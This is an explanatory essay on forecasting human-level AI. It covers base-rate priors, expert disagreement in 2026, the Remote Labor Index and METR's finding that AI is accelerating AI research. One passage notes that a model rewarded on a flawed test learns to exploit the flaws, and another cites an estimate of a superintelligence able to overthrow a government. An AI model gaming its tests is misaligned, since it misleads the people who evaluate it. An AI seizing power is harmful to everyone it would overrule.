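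Some forecasters have improved their methods, though. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, then calculated when a developer could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her assumptions held up very well, but that the resulting date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. The judgment about the date is premature, because it compares her forecast with newer forecasts and not with the arrival of AGI. But the review shows that a model can be useful before its predicted date, because other people can check its assumptions. Simon and Minsky offered critics nothing comparable in the 1960s.

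If today's forecasters were as unreliable as the founders, their dates would be less certain, but human-level AI would not necessarily come later than they say. Suppose a forecaster has typically been wrong by twenty years, sometimes too early and sometimes too late. If she now says 2045, it would be sensible to take seriously any date from the late 2020s to the 2060s. Only a consistent bias would justify moving the central date. Armstrong and Sotala similarly concluded from their data that people should greatly increase their uncertainty about any predicted date.

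Finally, inventions that eventually arrive can have the same long run of failed forecasts that the argument treats as a sign of further failure. Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion failed in 1967. A critic who used that failure in 1990 to dismiss a new ten-year forecast would have been wrong, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Other promised inventions have never appeared, so the chess example doesn't show that human-level AI is near. The question is how much a given number of failures should lower our expectations.

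### What seventy years without success imply

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. His rule starts by treating every daily chance from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible, then adjusts with each day's result. This is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to the record. After *n* failed trials and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore 1/(*n* + 2).

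Treat each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a failed attempt to build human-level AI. After 70 failures, the chance of success next year is 1/72, or 1.4 percent, and the chance of another failure is 71/72. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is 72/73, and so on. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 0.88.

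That leaves a chance of about 12 percent that human-level AI arrives within ten years. In general, after *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). So seventy years of failure don't justify dismissing the chance of success in the next ten, even if we ignore what AI can now do.

The rule's answer depends on what counts as a trial and when the trials began, so the rule is less objective than it looks. The table uses invented numbers of doublings and researcher-years to show how much these choices matter.

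| What counts as one trial | Failures so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month since 1956 | 840 | 120 | 12% |
| A year since 1956 | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A year since 2000 | 26 | 10 | 27% |
| A year since 2012 | 14 | 10 | 40% |
| A doubling of the computing power used in AI | 50 | 15 | 23% |
| A year of work by one researcher | 1 million | 1 million | 50% |

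Counting in months instead of years makes almost no difference by now. Counting effort instead of time makes a large difference, because the field has grown so much. If researchers do as much work in the next decade as in the previous seven combined, the rule gives even odds of success. There is also a case for the later starting dates, since computers with roughly the processing power of a brain first became affordable around 2000, by some estimates, and deep learning took off in 2012. A critic could reply that anyone can get a higher probability by claiming that serious attempts began recently.

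A deeper problem is that Laplace's rule starts out far too optimistic. Davidson points out in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) that the rule would have given the Dartmouth group a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Nobody should have believed that about such an ambitious project. Because the rule starts so high, it is still too optimistic after 70 failures.

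Davidson therefore replaces the 50 percent with a more realistic chance for the first year, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He supports this in *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* with the history of other technologies. Even the best examples of rapid progress he could list took more than 50 years on average to reach their milestones, and the list leaves out the many projects that failed.

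With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance for next year after 70 failures is 1 in 370, and the chance for the next ten years is about 2.6 percent. This is much lower than Laplace's 12 percent, but most of the difference comes from the starting assumption. Seventy years of failure have reduced the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, about a fifth. Someone who thinks human-level AI very unlikely by 2036 must have thought from the beginning that it would take centuries, or have other evidence.

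Davidson also counted computing power and researchers' work as trials. Combining several versions, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8 percent, though plausible choices gave anything from 1 to 18 percent. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, calls the method useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning. Nobody could say when the first attempt to build AGI ended and the second began. Davidson replies that the trials are a convenient way to describe uncertainty about the total effort required, and that other formulas give similar results. This reply defends the mathematics better than it defends the choice of 1 in 300, which he admits is subjective.

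The method also, by design, excludes how close today's systems are to the goal. It would have produced the same result in 2026 whether the best AI could prove new theorems or only play draughts. It is therefore a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but the forecast should also take into account what current systems can do.

### How much does enthusiasm prove?

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in. The size of the update depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if human-level AI were near than if it were far away.

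On Laplace's 12 percent, human-level AI arrives within ten years in 12 of 100 possible worlds with the same history of failure as ours. Suppose experts and investors are excited about AI in all 12. People have also been excited in most decades since 1956, so suppose they are excited in 66 of the other 88 worlds too. Human-level AI is then near in 12 of the 78 worlds with enthusiasm, so learning that people are enthusiastic raises the probability from 12 percent to 12/78, or about 15 percent.

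If false alarms had been rare, enthusiasm would be strong evidence that human-level AI is near. If people were excited in only 8 of the 88 worlds where it is far off, the probability would rise from 12 percent to 12/20, or 60 percent. Past false alarms make today's enthusiasm nearly worthless as evidence, but they don't push the probability below the original 12 percent. That would require people to be *less* excited when human-level AI was near than when it was far off, and nobody has offered a good reason to expect that.

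No single system in earlier waves could write large programs and prove important new theorems. Suppose such a system exists in all 12 of the worlds where human-level AI is near. If it also exists in 6 of the 66 enthusiastic worlds where human-level AI is far off, the probability that human-level AI is near rises to 12/18, or 67 percent. If it exists in 33 of them, the probability is only 12/45, or 27 percent.

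The disagreement comes down to that one number, which we can't get from history. We can count the decades in which people were excited about AI and nothing came of it, but machines had never proved important theorems before, so we have no past cases that show how often human-level AI is still far away when they do. Two people can therefore agree about the entire record of failed forecasts and still reach very different conclusions about the present.

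### What could outweigh the record

Evidence can outweigh the record of failed forecasts only if it would be surprising in a world where human-level AI was far off. Earlier waves also had confident experts, large investments and impressive demonstrations, so more of them adds little. Good performance on long, unfamiliar tasks across many occupations would be much stronger evidence, especially if a single system achieved it without special preparation for each task. No earlier wave produced that, and it would directly test the range of abilities that human-level AI requires.

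A record of successful shorter-term forecasts would help too, if the forecaster used the same method for both. Someone who correctly predicts AI's abilities for each of the next three years deserves more trust about the fourth. It is less clear how much further ahead that trust should extend. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions already resolved and their views about risks over the rest of the century. Individual forecasters also did no better on the short-term questions than a simple formula that continued the existing trend.

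The sceptics' case would also grow stronger if AI stopped improving while developers kept adding computing power. That would count for more than another quiet decade like the 1990s, when far less effort went into the field. With the invented figures for computing power, fifteen more doublings without success would reduce the chance of success in the next doubling from 1/52 to 1/67, or by 22 percent. In the version that counts years, ten more years without success would reduce the yearly chance by only 12 percent.

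One question in the same tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and specialists gave it 9 percent.

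## Why do experts now disagree about how near human-level AI is?

In late 2026, some experts expect human-level AI in 2027, others don't expect it before 2040, and a few think it already exists. They disagree partly because they define "human-level AI" differently. Their biggest disagreement about facts is whether AI will soon speed up its own development enough to remove its present weaknesses within a few years.

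### Different dates for different machines

Shane Legg uses one of the lowest bars, a "minimal AGI" that can do the cognitive tasks most people do. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with his forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Digg reported that on 25 November he gave a provisional 65 percent chance of minimal AGI before 2028. He expects "full AGI", which could also develop new scientific theories and compose symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI, The Decoder reports. Legg could therefore say AGI will arrive in "2027" or "the early 2030s", depending on which definition he uses.

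Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, has set a much higher bar. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him in January defining AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. It would have to match Einstein's discovery of general relativity and Picasso's invention of a new kind of art, and he added the physical skill of elite athletes. He expected this in five to ten years. By October he estimated that AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. If he was still using the January definition, his view of the facts changed a great deal in nine months. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously.

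Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, shares the January definition but expects no such system this decade, so the two men disagree about facts.

Other forecasters are predicting when AI will go beyond human level. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said earlier this year that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), from the newsletter thezvi, the safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

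Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked two forecasters how likely it was that a rapid burst of self-improvement would make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, thought it more likely than not. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance at 10 to 20 percent.

| Expert | What has to arrive | Estimate in 2026 |
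|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year |
| Legg | An agent that does the cognitive tasks most people do | 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Hassabis | AGI (in January, everything the best people can do) | 2028 or 2029 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
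| Marcus | AGI, by Hassabis's January definition | Not this decade |
| Erdil | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |

### Does human-level AI already exist?

Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have recently claimed that AGI has arrived, which Legg calls premature. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk reports that Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already be here. At Davos in January, an interviewer told Hassabis that Sam Altman of OpenAI wished everyone could agree that AI had "whooshed by" AGI. Hassabis answered that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term.

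The best argument for the claim is the breadth of what one model can do. A single model can now converse in dozens of languages, write large programs, explain a contract and prove new theorems, and no single person can do all of that. Supporters can also repeat the old complaint that critics keep raising the standard. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's version: "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

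But models still can't take over some ordinary jobs. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, goes further and describes today's systems as worse than people at almost everything, even though he expects superintelligence by 2030. His description is plausible because well-specified programming and mathematics are only a small part of the work people do.

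The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the question. She told Scientific American in 2024 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because mental abilities can work against each other. Young children, for example, are very flexible learners but poor planners. Such trade-offs are a good reason not to expect one score to capture a machine's intelligence, but people can still ask which jobs a machine can do.

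Kaplan and Hassabis disagree mostly about the definition of AGI, since they could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether it exists. If human-level AI has to cover the full range of intellectual work, it does not exist yet. Evidence from paid work is a better guide to how far off it is than the definitions are.

### Do gains in mathematics and software carry over?

Leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. They reached Olympiad gold in 2025, and in 2026, according to Patel, one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Models have improved similarly at programming. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, takes the longest software tasks that a model can complete about half the time and measures how long they take a human programmer. Understanding AI reports that this time rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for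 Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a doubling about every five months.

Mathematics and programming suit the way developers now train models. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A computer can check a proof or run a piece of software in seconds. But nobody can automatically grade a thousand edits of a documentary, and the results of a business decision may take years to appear.

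In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with a well-known explainer of mathematics, Patel recalls asking three years earlier whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold would be AGI. Sanderson had expected it to be one more benchmark, and he was right, since the models that won gold in 2025 could not do most office jobs.

Even within mathematics, progress has been uneven. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI is starting to automate proof, but that very little evidence shows it can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Mathematicians are also divided. In July, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was joining OpenAI's safety team, said that AI would "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do. But more than 20 mathematicians were interviewed for Understanding AI's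 *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and many had found AI helpful only in limited ways and expected it to complement them. Those interviews took place before the Millennium Prize result, which may have changed some minds.

#### The Remote Labor Index

The best evidence that the gains reach messier work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. An AI agent attempts each project using the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared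 with about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is improving only at proofs and code. Many of these projects can't be checked automatically, and a professional typically needed more than a day to finish one.

But the index leaves out some of the hardest parts of a job. It excludes physical work and any work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, so an agent never has to notice that the client wants something different from what the brief says. Each project is also separate, so nothing an agent learned from one would help with the next.

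A score of 41 percent is also less useful to a client than it may seem. If an agent does ten projects, the client has to inspect all ten to find the four or so that are acceptable. An agent that succeeded only a little more often but reliably flagged its own failures could be much more useful. On the other hand, the agent's work is compared with work that clients had paid for, so an average freelancer would probably not score 100 percent either.

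Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to keep doing the omitted work. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor compare AI's importance to the industrial revolution's but expect its effects to spread gradually. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) says that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics. In a later post, he predicts that people will hand over any task they understand well enough to specify, and keep the essential work in between, which is hard to formalise. If he is right, a system could score nearly 100 percent on the Remote Labor Index and still be unable to replace a freelancer who finds clients, works out what they want and handles their complaints.

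### Are present methods enough?

In early 2025, AAAI, the main American AI society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. It found that 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Journalists often cited this as evidence that most experts thought the industry was on the wrong track.

Some of the survey's respondents may have taken "current approaches" to mean training larger networks on more text. Developers soon stopped relying on that alone. They also trained models on checkable problems, gave them tools, and let them work for hours before answering, so progress since the survey does not show that those respondents were wrong. They could have been right in 2025 that size alone would not be enough, and still badly wrong about how soon the missing methods would arrive.

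Other respondents probably meant that large language models in general would stop improving well short of human ability. The evidence since then counts heavily against this view, because the systems that proved theorems and did freelance projects were developed from the same models. It doesn't refute the view, since no system yet has the full range of human abilities.

Yann LeCun still holds the second view. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. In September he told an audience in Paris that they are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). His alternative is a "world model". His design, called JEPA, learns an internal representation of its surroundings and predicts how that representation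 will change, whereas a language model predicts the next word. For a falling cup, such a system would predict something abstract, such as that the cup will hit the floor and probably break, rather than every pixel of the next image.

This might well be a better way to learn about the physical world, but language models might still reach human level at desk work. LeCun and Hassabis each have a company built on their own answer. The dispute could also become one about words. If developers combine a language model with a world model and the result does everything people do, LeCun could say that language models were not enough, while supporters of language models could say that they supplied most of the ability.

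### Learning on the job

A language model usually can't learn from its mistakes on the job as a new employee can, because its weights stay fixed after training. Developers partly make up for this by letting it write notes and read them later.

Suppose a video editor learns over six months that a client hates fast cuts, except in trailers, and likes the music to begin before the picture. A human editor develops a feel for what the client wants. A model can record both preferences, but it must first identify them as important, and then apply a growing set of notes correctly to every new film.

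In April, Hassabis listed continual learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning among the problems researchers must solve before AGI arrives. Patel had argued for a year and a half that the lack of continual learning limits what models can do at work, and he still thinks so. He changed his forecast date because he now expects AI systems to help solve the problem. Kokotajlo similarly expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" once AI has taken over AI research.

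The rise in the Remote Labor Index shows that models can improve a great deal without solving this problem, though only on projects that need no experience with a particular client. Patel proposes measuring the problem more directly, by how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. People learn new games much faster than current models do. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game sold on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. Beating a game would not show how much practice the AI needed.

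### Can AI speed up its own development?

Some measurements now support I. J. Good's old idea of an intelligence explosion. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining unpublished data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

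Patel cites similar evidence from Anthropic, which reported that Claude was leading more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

#### How strong is the evidence?

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

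METR acknowledges weaknesses in the measurement. It relies on an index of easily checked tasks, on which AI improves fastest, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The acceleration is also clearest in models that Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a reader looking only at public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace.

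Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, reporting in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, with good reason. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Later models do speed programmers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, but METR can no longer measure by how much, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks to avoid working without AI.

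#### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the staff's figure may not be far off. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats progress as the product of the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the methods. If only efficiency has sped up, its pace must have more than doubled to double the overall pace of progress.

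Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, or 0.5 units a year. To reach 2 units while computing power still contributes 0.5, better methods must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments:

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power)

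With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The same calculation gives 2.6 times the labour if Anthropic's overall pace rose by a factor of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and 25 times if it rose by a factor of 3, the high end. The match with the staff's figure of 12 is therefore weak confirmation.

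Cotra argues more broadly that a faster pace produces better AI sooner, which could raise the pace again. She calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The assessment also led other forecasters to change their estimates. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

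#### Why the loop might fade

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but doubts that the process can sustain itself. An intelligence explosion requires each gain in ability to lead to another at least as large. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that to happen, which would mean that each gain now leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large. A first gain of 100 points would then lead to another 10 to 20, then 1 to 4, and the total would level off at about 111 to 125.

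In September, Naam argued that progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's findings have since weakened that argument considerably. His argument about diminishing returns has held up better. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. A doubled pace could be the start of an explosion or a single step up to a faster but steady rate.

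Erdil has similar doubts. He considers it unlikely that AI will use a fixed stock of chips so much more efficiently that ten years of progress take about six months, because he thinks there isn't enough evidence for it.

#### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel argues that AI companies can measure the kind of progress that matters to them. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes its models better. It can try thousands of changes and measure how well each resulting model predicts text it has never seen. Many advances also combined ideas that were already available. Patel attributes to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas the argument that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since researchers already knew its central mechanism. A persistent system that has read everything might find such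 combinations quickly.

Cindy Wu objects that choosing what to measure is most of the difficulty. If developers reward a model for a high score on a flawed test, they get a model that exploits the flaws. Patel answers that real improvements show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked for writing and images. This reply is good for basic learning methods but weaker for judgement or taste, which have no agreed measure.

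Narayanan instead compares AI research to software engineering. Many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, but they still need engineers. They release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. He expects people to be the bottleneck in AI research too. He also warns that researchers who all rely on similar models may end up with similar ideas.

People still have to choose the direction of the research, and the two comparisons differ on whether that will continue. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

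### Do physical skills count?

Hassabis included athletic ability in his January definition, while Legg's covers only cognitive tasks. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The narrower definition looks to a critic like making the goal easier, but it is also useful, because a machine that could do all desk work would be very important even if it couldn't do physical tasks.

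Experts disagree less about the facts of robotics, because robots still lag far behind people. Erdil expects robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. That would be impressive progress, but a care worker or plumber does hundreds of different tasks in places that nobody has prepared for a robot.

### Chips, power and adoption

Automated research still needs chips and electricity. Patel reports that over the summer of 2026, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 a day each. At that rate, each would use about $2.6 million worth a year. If automated research keeps needing more computing power for every advance, the supply of chips will limit its speed.

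METR saw no evidence that computing power, data or a lack of new methods would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Its conclusion is relevant to forecasts for 2027, but not to whether rapid growth could continue into the 2030s, when power stations and chip factories might matter more.

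In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that people often hold together: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Someone can accept the first and reject the third. Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because organisations take time to change.

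Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence about how capable AI is. In an interview, Christiano and Patel discussed why AI companies' revenue growth is slowing if progress has doubled. This may be partly because customers can't buy the models behind the latest acceleration. If adoption stayed slow for years after those models were released, that would be better evidence that they were missing something important.

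### Predictions that could settle the dispute

An agreed definition of human-level AI would end the argument between Kaplan and Hassabis, and close much of the apparent gap between Legg's date and Erdil's. Hassabis and Marcus would still disagree, as would Kokotajlo and Erdil, because in each case the two expect different things to happen.

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts can be tested first, but the result may not be decisive. Kokotajlo's probability that AI will beat every human expert before 2029 can be taken as 50 percent, and Erdil's as 20 percent. Erdil therefore gives an 80 percent chance that no such AI will arrive by then, and Kokotajlo gives 50 percent. If none does, a reader who initially found both views equally likely should be only about 62 percent confident in Erdil's. If such AI does arrive, the reader should be about 71 percent confident in Kokotajlo's.

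Measuring the pace of research again could be more informative, and the result could come sooner. If AI's contribution compounds as Cotra extrapolates, Anthropic's models should be improving far faster by late 2027 than the doubled rate METR found. If Naam is right about diminishing returns, the pace should level off unless Anthropic adds computing power much faster than before.
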